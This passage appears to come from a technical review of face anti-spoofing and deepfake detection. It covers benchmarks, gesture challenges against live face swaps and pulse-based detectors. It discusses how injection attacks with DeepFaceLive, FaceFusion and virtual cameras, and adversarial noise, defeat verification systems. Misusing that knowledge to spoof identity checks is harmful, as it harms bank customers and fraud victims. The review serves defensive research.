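| MoE-FFD (mixture of experts) | 17.3% | 30.5% | 46.0% |
| CLIP | 9.9% | 22.9% | 34.4% |
| CoOp (CLIP with learned prompts) | 14.8% | 43.1% | 72.0% |
| FA³-CLIP (CLIP with frequency features) | 8.3% | 35.8% | 44.4% |
| HiPTune | 7.3% | 14.3% | 25.7% |

CDCN++ came within one percentage point of HiPTune on new attack methods and did better than the other CLIP-based models in the table. FA³-CLIP was second best on familiar attacks, but its error on new ones was more than twice that of CDCN++, so a good score on familiar attacks does not reliably predict how well a detector will handle new ones.

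The counts of live videos suggest a flaw in the second and third protocols. UniAttackData+ draws on three older collections, and the training, validation and test sets may each take their live videos from a different one. HiFiMask has 54,600 videos, of which 40,950 show masks. The other 13,650 are live, exactly the number of live training videos in both protocols. The 1,000 live validation videos match one for each person in CASIA-SURF, and the 3,600 live test videos match two for each person in CeFA.

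If Liu and colleagues did divide the live faces by source, the detectors learned what a live face looks like from only 75 people. In the third protocol, they would then have had to accept live faces from CeFA, the source of many of the training fakes, and reject masks from HiFiMask, the source of all the live training faces. A network that had learned to recognise the source would tend to reject the live faces and accept the masks. This could help explain CoOp's AUC of 0.21 in that protocol, far worse than guessing. The high error rates may therefore reflect changes of camera and setting as well as new attacks.

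In *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that physical and digital attacks pull a single shared prompt in conflicting directions. They gave each category its own prompts and reduced the ACER on a subset of UniAttackData+ to 28.1%, compared with 34.9% for CLIP. Their comparison models scored nearly the same as in the third protocol, so this was probably also a test on new attack types.

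Training on all 54 attack types did not prepare a detector for unfamiliar datasets. Liu and colleagues trained HiPTune on both UniAttackData and UniAttackData+, then tested it on JFSFDB, a merger of nine older datasets. Its ACER was 32.9%, compared with 44.4% for CLIP. When they trained HiPTune on JFSFDB and UniAttackData+ and tested it on UniAttackData, its ACER was 8.6%. But UniAttackData and UniAttackData+ share people and several attack methods, so the test data differed much less from the training data.

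JFSFDB also tests whether joint training works better than two separate detectors. Liu and colleagues trained networks on physical attacks, deepfakes or both, and tested them on five datasets left out of training. The results are simple averages of the five equal error rates.

| Network | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Xception (convolutional) | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| CDCN++ (convolutional) | 36.1% | 36.6% |
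| CLIP | 20.9% | 22.4% |
| HiPTune | 16.1% | 12.3% |

Joint training made little difference to the convolutional networks and slightly worsened CLIP. HiPTune improved, mainly because its error on one deepfake collection, Celeb-DFv2, fell from 28.8% to 12.2%, though its error on another, DFDC, rose from 20.9% to 24.9%. Training on both kinds of attack removes the need to run two detectors, but it doesn't reliably improve detection of either kind on new data.

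### Simulating the missing attack

A competition on UniAttackData gave teams a reason to compensate for the missing category. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its 13 finalists. The winner, a team from the Chinese company Meituan, used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Its advantage came from the training images. When the training set had no physical attacks, the team drew moiré patterns on images to imitate screens. When it had no digital attacks, the team took a live face, altered its colour and position and blended it back into the same picture. This self-blending leaves traces like those of a face swap without a second person's face. The team also adjusted the weights of live and fake images in the loss.

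*Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024) takes the same approach. It matches each type of attack with a characteristic trace: moiré for replays, colour distortion for prints, facial artefacts for deepfakes and gradient noise for adversarial images.

| Rank | Main network | Attacks accepted | Live faces rejected | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
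| 2 | ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 0.4% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | Swin-Large (transformer) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | DINOv2 (transformer) | 0.3% | 34.0% | 17.1% |
| 8 | CLIP with a small classifier | 0.9% | 66.1% | 33.5% |
| 12 | MobileNetV3 (convolutional) | 7.5% | 67.2% | 37.3% |
| 13 | Vision transformer | 80.0% | 24.2% | 52.1% |

The competition scores aren't directly comparable with the 34.6% that a plain ResNet-50 had on unfamiliar categories, because the competition also tested familiar attacks. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the right simulated examples can make up for most of the missing ones. However, the team knew which category was missing and what traces it usually leaves, which a bank facing a new kind of attack doesn't know.

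Most of the weaker finalists blocked nearly all attacks but also rejected a third or more of the live faces. The seventh-placed team had an AUC of 0.98 but, at the threshold it used, rejected 53.9% of live faces.

### Is convolution to blame?

Convolutional networks took the first two places in the competition and also some of the last ones, so the results don't support the idea that convolution is the main weakness. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models often do better, but a ResNet-50 beat Swin-Large and the large version of DINOv2. The teams used different training images and methods, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

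In a closer comparison on UniAttackData, Liu and colleagues left either the deepfakes or the adversarial images out of training, kept the other attacks, and tested on the missing type.

| Detector | Unfamiliar deepfakes: ACER | AUC | Unfamiliar adversarial images: ACER | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.9% | 0.91 | 25.9% | 0.84 |
| CDCN | 12.3% | 0.94 | 16.3% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13.5% | 0.96 | 5.2% | 0.99 |
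| CLIP | 14.8% | 0.87 | 5.4% | 0.99 |
| HiPTune | 7.6% | 0.91 | 1.3% | 0.99 |

The vision transformer did much better than both convolutional networks on adversarial images. On deepfakes, ResNet-50 had the lowest ACER and the transformer had the highest AUC, so their ranking depends on whether performance is measured at one decision threshold or across all thresholds.

The adversarial result is the best evidence in these datasets of a weakness linked to convolution, but its cause is unclear. Noise transferred between related networks in earlier tests, so if Fang and colleagues computed their noise on convolutional image classifiers, it might disrupt another convolutional network more than a transformer. The good results on deepfakes are also hard to interpret, because both kinds of digital attack went through the step that combines an altered face with its background. Learning to detect one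 could therefore help detect the other for reasons unrelated to skin.

The vision transformer was no better than ResNet-50 when a whole attack category was missing from training, and it made more errors on familiar attacks. What the network learned in pretraining seems to matter more than whether it uses convolution. CLIP made about half as many errors as the plain ViT-B/16 on the unfamiliar categories, although its image network can also be a vision transformer and has the same basic design as ViT-B/16 in SUEDE and HiPTune.

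### Foundation models and language models in 2026

CLIP is a foundation model, a large network trained on general data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Three papers from 2026 extend this approach, though their tests differ considerably.

In *UniShield*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. They began with a diagram linking each type of attack to visible clues, such as lattice patterns or inconsistent geometry, and used it to write 52,025 questions and answers about face images. They trained the model on these, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers and explanations consistent with the diagram.

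| Model | Images classified correctly | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| UniShield, larger version | 99.6% | 0.47% |
| CDCN | 98.4% | 1.17% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no special training | 80.2% | 42.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, no special training | 31.4% | 36.7% |

The accuracy figures are misleading because almost all the test images were attacks. A model that called every image an attack would match CLIP's 93.6% accuracy and 50% average error. GPT-5.2's 80.2% accuracy is poor by that standard, while Gemini-3-Pro, despite its low accuracy, had the smaller average error of the two. In a related test, Gemini-3-Pro recognised every real face but only 14.6% of digital attacks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro now have successors, so these scores are weak evidence of how current general-purpose models perform.

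Before training, the model behind the larger UniShield had an average error of 48.6%, close to guessing. Training on the questions and answers reduced the error to 0.67%, and rewarding consistent explanations reduced it further to 0.47%. CDCN, a convolutional network from 2020, had an error less than one percentage point higher. All of these attacks were of familiar types, and Li and colleagues leave unfamiliar ones to future work.

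UniShield also explains its decisions, which could help an employee reviewing a rejected selfie. But the model is rewarded for mentioning clues that the diagram links to the correct attack, whether or not those clues are visible in the picture. It could get the reward by listing the usual signs of a printed photo, even if it detected the print some other way.

Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, asked how much general-purpose models already know about attacks. Besides prints and screens, they tested morphs, which blend two people's faces so that a matcher may accept the picture as either person. They compared 16 multimodal language models and 30 image networks, using each in one or more of five ways:

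- They asked an unmodified language model for a score between 0 and 1.
- They took the scores that the language model gave to 40 variants of "yes" and "no" as its next word, and trained a small classifier on them.
- They trained the language model on questions about attacks.
- They left an image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features.
- They trained the image network itself.

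The second method can recover information missing from the written answer, because a model that answers "yes" for two pictures may still give "yes" a much lower score for one of them. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that general-purpose models hold substantial information about attacks, and that the models they trained achieved the best results yet on unfamiliar datasets. Including morphs brings the study closer to digital forgery, but it did not test face swaps injected in place of a live selfie.

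A detector called DINOFAS addresses the objection that the absence of recapture traces is not evidence of life. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, adapted DINOv3, a transformer pretrained on general images, to learn a single reference point for live faces. The spoof score is the distance from that point:

d(x) = ‖z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖‖

Here z is the image's feature vector and c is the learned reference point. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance ranges from 0 for identical directions to 2 for opposite ones. Training pulls live faces to within about 0.5 of the reference point and pushes spoofs beyond about 1.6.

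In principle, this detector could reject a deepfake it was not trained on because the image was too far from a live face. But the training also uses spoofs, so the features still depend on which fakes the developers supplied. A deepfake that differed from live faces only in ways the network had learned to ignore would land near the reference point.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained DINOFAS on three collections of print and screen attacks at a time and tested it on a fourth. The test attacks were of broadly familiar kinds, and the average error was 9.09%. When they trained it only on synthetic data and tested it on the four real collections, the error was 21.4%, compared with 27.0% for a ResNet and 23.3% for another vision transformer. The attacks in these collections are presentation attacks, so the results don't show how DINOFAS would handle an injected face swap.

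### Stored noise and adaptive attackers

None of the results on adversarial images in this section test an adaptive attacker, who computes new noise against the detector in use. UniAttackData contains stored adversarial images from six published methods, and UniAttackData+ contains images from 16. In both datasets, the noise was computed before the detectors were trained on it. UniShield takes its adversarial images from UniAttackData, so it was also tested on fixed examples.

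The larger collection includes images made with projected gradient descent and with methods designed to fool vision transformers. A stored image from one of these methods is still a much weaker test than running the method against the detector. Adversarial training recomputes the noise as the network changes, but these datasets reuse the same images, so a network trained on them can learn the patterns that particular methods leave.

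The stored noise also differs in purpose from the noise in earlier sections, which was added to a print or screen so that the detector would accept it. Fang and colleagues added the stored noise to live faces and labelled the results as attacks, which is reasonable because noise on a genuine face can make a matcher mistake one person for another. A network can therefore score well on UniAttackData by treating any sign of computed noise as suspicious, but that doesn't guarantee it will resist noise chosen to make it output "live".

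Several detectors, including CLIP and HiPTune, recognised all or nearly all of the stored adversarial images in UniShield's test. Those scores aren't comparable to the white-box results from 2024, because that attack used each detector's own gradients. For a fair comparison, an experimenter would have to take prints and deepfakes that the joint detector rejects, add noise computed from the gradients of the whole detector, including any gate that chooses experts, and count how many then pass.

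Transformers offer no obvious protection against adversarial examples. In 2022, Yang and colleagues defeated a Swin Transformer with a single gradient step. An attacker could also target a language model, because the "yes" and "no" scores that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used as features also depend on the pixels.

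## Gestures and pulse as evidence beyond texture

A detector that fails on texture might do better with evidence that a still picture doesn't contain. Researchers have mainly tried using how a face responds to an unexpected instruction and how its colour changes with each heartbeat. In principle, neither depends on how lifelike the skin looks, but in experiments both kinds of detector have relied heavily on errors that the generating software makes.

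### Why random gestures are hard to fake

A random instruction, such as "turn left", can stop an attacker who replays a stolen video of the victim, because the recording can't respond. No single-image detector can stop this attack, since the video shows real skin. A live face swap can follow the instruction, however, because the swapped face copies the attacker's movements. In 2022, commercial action checks accepted many fakes because the faces made the right movements.

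*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed setting a task that is easy for a person but hard for a generator, such as turning the head to a steep angle or pressing on the nose. The fake then either doesn't perform the action or shows large artefacts. The reasoning is that an attacker would struggle to collect training data covering so many unusual situations.

*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes which parts of live face-swapping software can fail. The software processes each frame in several steps. One network finds the face and another marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. The software straightens the face, a further network redraws it with the victim's features, and the last steps blend it into the frame and adjust its colour. Each step works well only on a limited range of inputs. Sharply turned heads, for instance, are rare in the networks' training data.

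Mittal and colleagues recorded 47 people performing eight tasks and made deepfakes from the recordings. Human judges separated real from fake videos with an AUC of 0.886, and an automatic scoring model reached 0.801.

### An experiment with two live face-swap tools

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of newer tools in live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and twelve attacks, for 108 sessions in total. In half of the attacks, DeepFaceLive replaced the volunteer's face using a ready-made model of another person. In the other half, FaceFusion did so from four photographs. A virtual camera passed the altered video to the verification system, so these were injection attacks.

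Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine actions in random order. The volunteers had to turn or lean, change expression, cover part of the face with a hand, or do two things at once, such as covering the mouth while turning left. One part of the system checked that they had performed each action, and a deepfake detector called UCF scored every frame. Firc and colleagues did not retrain UCF, and its training data had included no output from either tool.

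UCF's average score separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 when the volunteers held still and 0.988 when they performed the gestures. UCF checks individual frames for signs of synthesis, and the gestures are meant to produce more of these signs. The method still depends on appearance, but the attacker no longer chooses the pose. A tool that could draw a turned or half-covered face without visible errors would remove much of the benefit.

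Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with gestures. The lower figure comes from two seconds of video, while the higher one averages at least five further stretches, or windows. Averaging several noisy scores gives a steadier one even if the person never moves. Suppose the scores for genuine and attack sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then:

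AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.878 corresponds to d = 1.65. Averaging six independent windows of the same quality multiplies d by √6, which gives 4.04 and an AUC of 0.998, even without gestures. Averaging would help less in a real session, where the windows are not independent because the face, the lighting and the tool stay the same. But the experiment had no sessions in which people held still for longer, so it can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of gestures.

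Scores for single actions are a fairer comparison, because each comes from one window.

| Action | DeepFaceLive: AUC | FaceFusion: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning and leaning raised the AUC against both tools, but the 95% confidence interval for every improvement in the table includes zero. So the data don't establish that any one kind of gesture helps.

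FaceFusion was harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they held still, with the AUC falling from 0.910 to 0.840. This was the only one of the eight comparisons with holding still whose confidence interval excluded zero. If no gesture had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so the drop could be a coincidence. But one would also expect a drop from FaceFusion's optional mask, which keeps objects in front of the face, such as a hand, out of the swap. Firc and colleagues had switched the mask on and ran no sessions without it, so they could not tell whether it caused the drop.

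### Error rates and response times

The whole system, which combined several scores and set a time limit for each action, accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Even if every session is treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.3% to 10% for attacks accepted and from 3% to 26% for genuine sessions rejected.

Firc and colleagues also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, and did not record how many there were. The system is designed to reject such sessions, so in use it might turn away more than 11.1% of genuine customers and stop more attacks than the figures suggest.

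The experiment also measured how long the system took to confirm each action. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Confirmation took longer during attacks for all six volunteers, and the average time per session, used alone, gave an AUC of 0.732. The delay was most informative when the volunteers covered their faces, with an AUC of 0.800 for single windows, although this gesture produced the weakest visual evidence against FaceFusion.

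Timing depends less on the face's appearance than any other evidence in this experiment. But the delay includes the time taken to generate the fake and pass it through the virtual camera, so a faster computer might shorten it. Mittal and colleagues found that a related tool produced 1.2 frames per second on an ordinary processor and 23.5 with a graphics card. A genuine customer with a slow phone or a stiff neck could also be mistaken for an attacker. Firc and colleagues recommend calibrating the time limits separately for each deployment.

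The study tested only six volunteers, aged 24 to 51 and from one broad ethnic group, who sat close to a webcam in daylight. It is best read as a demonstration that the method can work. The AUC over the gestures stayed between 0.983 and 0.998 when the researchers left out each volunteer in turn, so no single person produced the main result. The study can't show how well the system would work for much older customers, people from other ethnic groups or someone using a phone in poor light.

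The researchers also didn't test an attacker who adds computed noise to the swapped video. The attacker would have to compute the noise quickly enough for a live session, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

### How a camera measures a heartbeat

Each heartbeat sends extra blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin briefly darkens, usually by too little to see. The change is easily lost in the noise of a single pixel, but a program can recover it by averaging the colour over the whole face, which cancels much of the noise, and tracking that average from frame to frame. If the strongest rhythm repeats 1.2 times a second, the heart rate is 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats per minute. Researchers call this method remote photoplethysmography and commonly look for rhythms between 0.7 and 4 hertz (cycles per second), or 42 to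 240 beats per minute.

Movement and changes in lighting can alter the colour far more than blood does. A method called CHROM reduces this problem by combining the three colour channels. It divides each channel's average by its mean over time to get R, G and B, and then calculates:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY, where α = (standard deviation of X) / (standard deviation of Y)

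If a lamp brightens all three channels by 1%, X rises by 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point and Y by 1.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1. When α is close to 1, the two changes cancel. A heartbeat affects green more strongly than red, so it changes X and Y differently and remains in the result.

Anti-spoofing researchers first used the pulse to detect prints and masks, which have no blood flow. A video of a live person is harder to reject this way because it can preserve their pulse, and this includes a stolen video that an attacker injects.

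### Pulse and appearance on the same data

*Benchmarking Joint Face Spoofing and Forgery Detection with Visual and Physiological Cues* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of evidence by training vision transformers on four datasets containing prints, replays, masks and deepfakes, then testing them on five others. One model received face images, another received colour changes from six regions of the face over 300 frames, and a third combined both. The table shows AUC on the five test datasets.

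| Test collection | Attacks | Appearance | Pulse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | prints and replays | 0.980 | 0.647 | 0.979 |
| ROSE-YOUTU | prints, replays and paper masks | 0.956 | 0.739 | 0.925 |
| 3DMask | masks | 0.671 | 0.793 | 0.887 |
| DFDC | deepfakes | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.673 |
| Celeb-DFv2 | deepfakes | 0.898 | 0.672 | 0.796 |

On the masks in 3DMask, the pulse model did better than the appearance model, and combining the two helped considerably. Even there, the pulse model's advantage depends on the choice of network, because a ResNet-50 given only pictures reached 0.796.

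On deepfakes, the pulse model and the combined model both did worse than the appearance model. Yu and colleagues note that head movement and heavy compression can hide the pulse. Public deepfake collections often contain both. The model results are four years old, but they show that adding a pulse signal doesn't automatically make a deepfake detector better.

### Deepfakes with someone else's heartbeat

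Many early pulse detectors relied on the assumption that making a deepfake destroys the pulse signal. Seibold and colleagues tested this assumption in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025). They filmed twelve people in a studio and recorded the pulse of some of them with an electrocardiogram and an optical skin sensor. They then made 858 face swaps by training a separate network for each pair of people, and another 32 with DeepFaceLive.

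Their program aligned the face in every frame, extracted the colour signal and subtracted rhythms also present in the background. For genuine videos, the heart rates it estimated differed from the measured ones by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. For the fakes, they compared the estimates with the pulse of the person in the driving video, whose movements the fake copies. The average difference was 1.85 beats per minute for their own swaps and 3.24 for those from DeepFaceLive.

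The fakes therefore had a realistic heartbeat, which came from the driving video. Face-swap software redraws each frame from a real one, so small changes in skin colour can carry over. The signal was weaker in the fakes but still strong enough to give a plausible heart rate.

A bank that wants to use the pulse to detect live face swaps has a serious problem. The attacker is alive and sitting in front of a real camera, so a correct measurement would show the attacker's heartbeat in the video of the victim's face.

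In *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) provide some evidence for pulse detection. They started with 198 real videos of 81 people, all recorded with a contact sensor, and from these made 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers, a form of reenactment.

| Videos | Average heart-rate error, beats per minute | AUC of pulse-only detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 | not applicable |
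| Face swaps | 5.70 | 0.893 |
| Motion transfers | 12.51 | 0.953 |

The swaps damaged the original pulse but kept much of it, and the motion transfers damaged it more. A second detector, which used expression, head pose and gaze, had an AUC of only 0.512 on the swaps because swaps keep the driving video's movements. Combining pulse and movement information raised the AUC on swaps to 0.928.

It isn't clear that the pulse-only detector succeeded by detecting damage to the pulse. Yang and colleagues also compared each recovered pulse directly with the sensor's recording, and the best single measure of the difference separated real videos from swaps with an AUC of 0.655. The detector did much better without access to the sensor. It had far more information than one number, so it may have detected subtler damage to the pulse, but it could also have used something else in the video.

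### Testing whether the cue is a pulse

D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues raised this doubt earlier in *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection* (2023). They took eight videos with a measured pulse and swapped each person's face with every other person's. They tested a detector twice, once using only the frequencies of a human heartbeat and once with those frequencies removed. On uncompressed videos, the detector was more accurate without those frequencies.

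Heavy compression generally reversed the result. D'Amelio and colleagues suggest that compression smoothed away the other artefacts but left some of the heart-rate signal. The experiment used only eight videos and one face-swap tool, so it can't establish how common either pattern is, but it shows that a detector can use a "pulse" signal successfully without relying on the pulse itself.

*PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) tested a pulse detector on talking-face deepfakes, which animate a single photograph to match a soundtrack. These fakes have no driving video to inherit a heartbeat from, so a pulse detector ought to do well. The detector reached an AUC of 0.826, compared with 0.576 for DeepFakesON-Phys, an older detector whose developers had reported 0.999 on face swaps. Harraq and Aldwairi wrote that they had not established that their detector was responding to a heartbeat.

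*Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) examines pulse as evidence for detecting deepfakes. It uses Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity videos and deepfakes made with 22 methods, and takes the first 160 frames of each video so that differences in sampling can't give the fakes away. It tests the detectors on nine people who do not appear in the training data.

On talking faces, a small network that received only the CHROM signal reached an AUC of 0.998. With the output of RhythmFormer, a modern network built to measure the pulse, the AUC was instead 0.869. If the detectors had relied on the heartbeat, the better pulse measurement should have given the higher AUC.

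Harraq and Aldwairi then repeated the test with signals from the background, with the frames shuffled, and with only some frequencies kept. The table shows the AUC using CHROM on three kinds of fake from Celeb-DF++ and on FaceForensics++.

| Signal | Talking faces | Reenactment | Face swaps | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.694 |
| Background | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.720 | 0.537 |
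| Face, frames shuffled | 0.521 | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Face, 0.7–4 Hz only | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Face, 4–12 Hz only | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.637 |

The detector identified talking faces and reenactments as reliably from the wall behind a person, which has no pulse, as from the person's skin. Shuffling the frames removed the signal, so the detector must have depended on how the colour changed over time. Colour changes at frequencies above the heart-rate range were more informative than those within it. On face swaps, the kind of fake used in the gesture experiment, the heart-rate frequencies alone were barely better than guessing.

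### Flicker and the origin of a video

The main cue in talking faces was a rapid flicker in colour. Video at 25 frames per second can capture frequencies up to 12.5 Hz, at which the colour rises in one frame and falls in the next. The fakes had 26% of their signal's power between 12 and 12.5 Hz, compared with 1.4% for real videos.

Harraq and Aldwairi altered the signals to confirm that this mattered. Adding the same amount of flicker to real signals made the detector classify 99.8% of them as fake. Removing everything above 8 Hz from the fakes made it accept 97% of them as real. When they instead added an artificial heartbeat to the fakes, it accepted 2.5%, hardly more than the original 2.0%.

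To find the source of the flicker, they used the reenactment tool LivePortrait to regenerate real videos, with each video serving as its own source. When the tool animated the face from the first frame alone, the CHROM signal distinguished the copy from its original with an AUC of up to 0.931. When it rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC fell to 0.582. This suggests that the flicker appears when software generates a moving sequence from a still picture, perhaps because nothing keeps the small colour errors consistent from one frame to the next. The test used only 32 to 34 clips of each kind. The flicker was also much weaker than in the talking-face collection, so some of the flicker in that collection probably has another cause.

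Flicker is still evidence beyond texture, and a detector could use it without treating it as a heartbeat. But the amount of flicker depends on how the fake was made. Face swaps, which start from real moving footage, had much less of it, and a generator that kept colours steady from frame to frame would produce even less.

The detectors also learned to recognise where a video came from. After training on Celeb-DF++, the CHROM detectors classified more than 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. They did much better on real YouTube videos collected in the same way as Celeb-DF's other real footage. Relying on a video's source is a shortcut, much like treating a face as live because the image has no recapture traces. In a bank's app, such a detector might reject a genuine customer because of an unfamiliar phone or type of video compression.

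A CLIP-based detector that used ordinary frames instead of pulse signals had the same problem, classifying 86% to 88% of the same real videos as fake. Adding a pulse signal and a frequency analysis of the lips didn't help, and on people who weren't in its training data, the AUC fell slightly from 0.957 to 0.938.

The study had only about 100 real test videos from Celeb-DF++. It had no measured heartbeats, so it shows what the detectors relied on but not whether each fake contained a pulse. Most of its detectors were simplified versions of published designs. Harraq and Aldwairi could run only one of the published detectors, DeepFakesON-Phys, and it again did little better than guessing on talking faces.

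Measuring blood flow in more detail may still be useful. Seibold and colleagues suggest checking how the pulse varies across the face, since a swap might copy the overall rhythm without reproducing a natural pattern of blood flow. In a preliminary experiment, a network they trained on maps of these local signals reached an AUC of 0.874. Tests with shuffled frames and with real videos from other sources would help show whether the network had learned about blood flow or found another shortcut.
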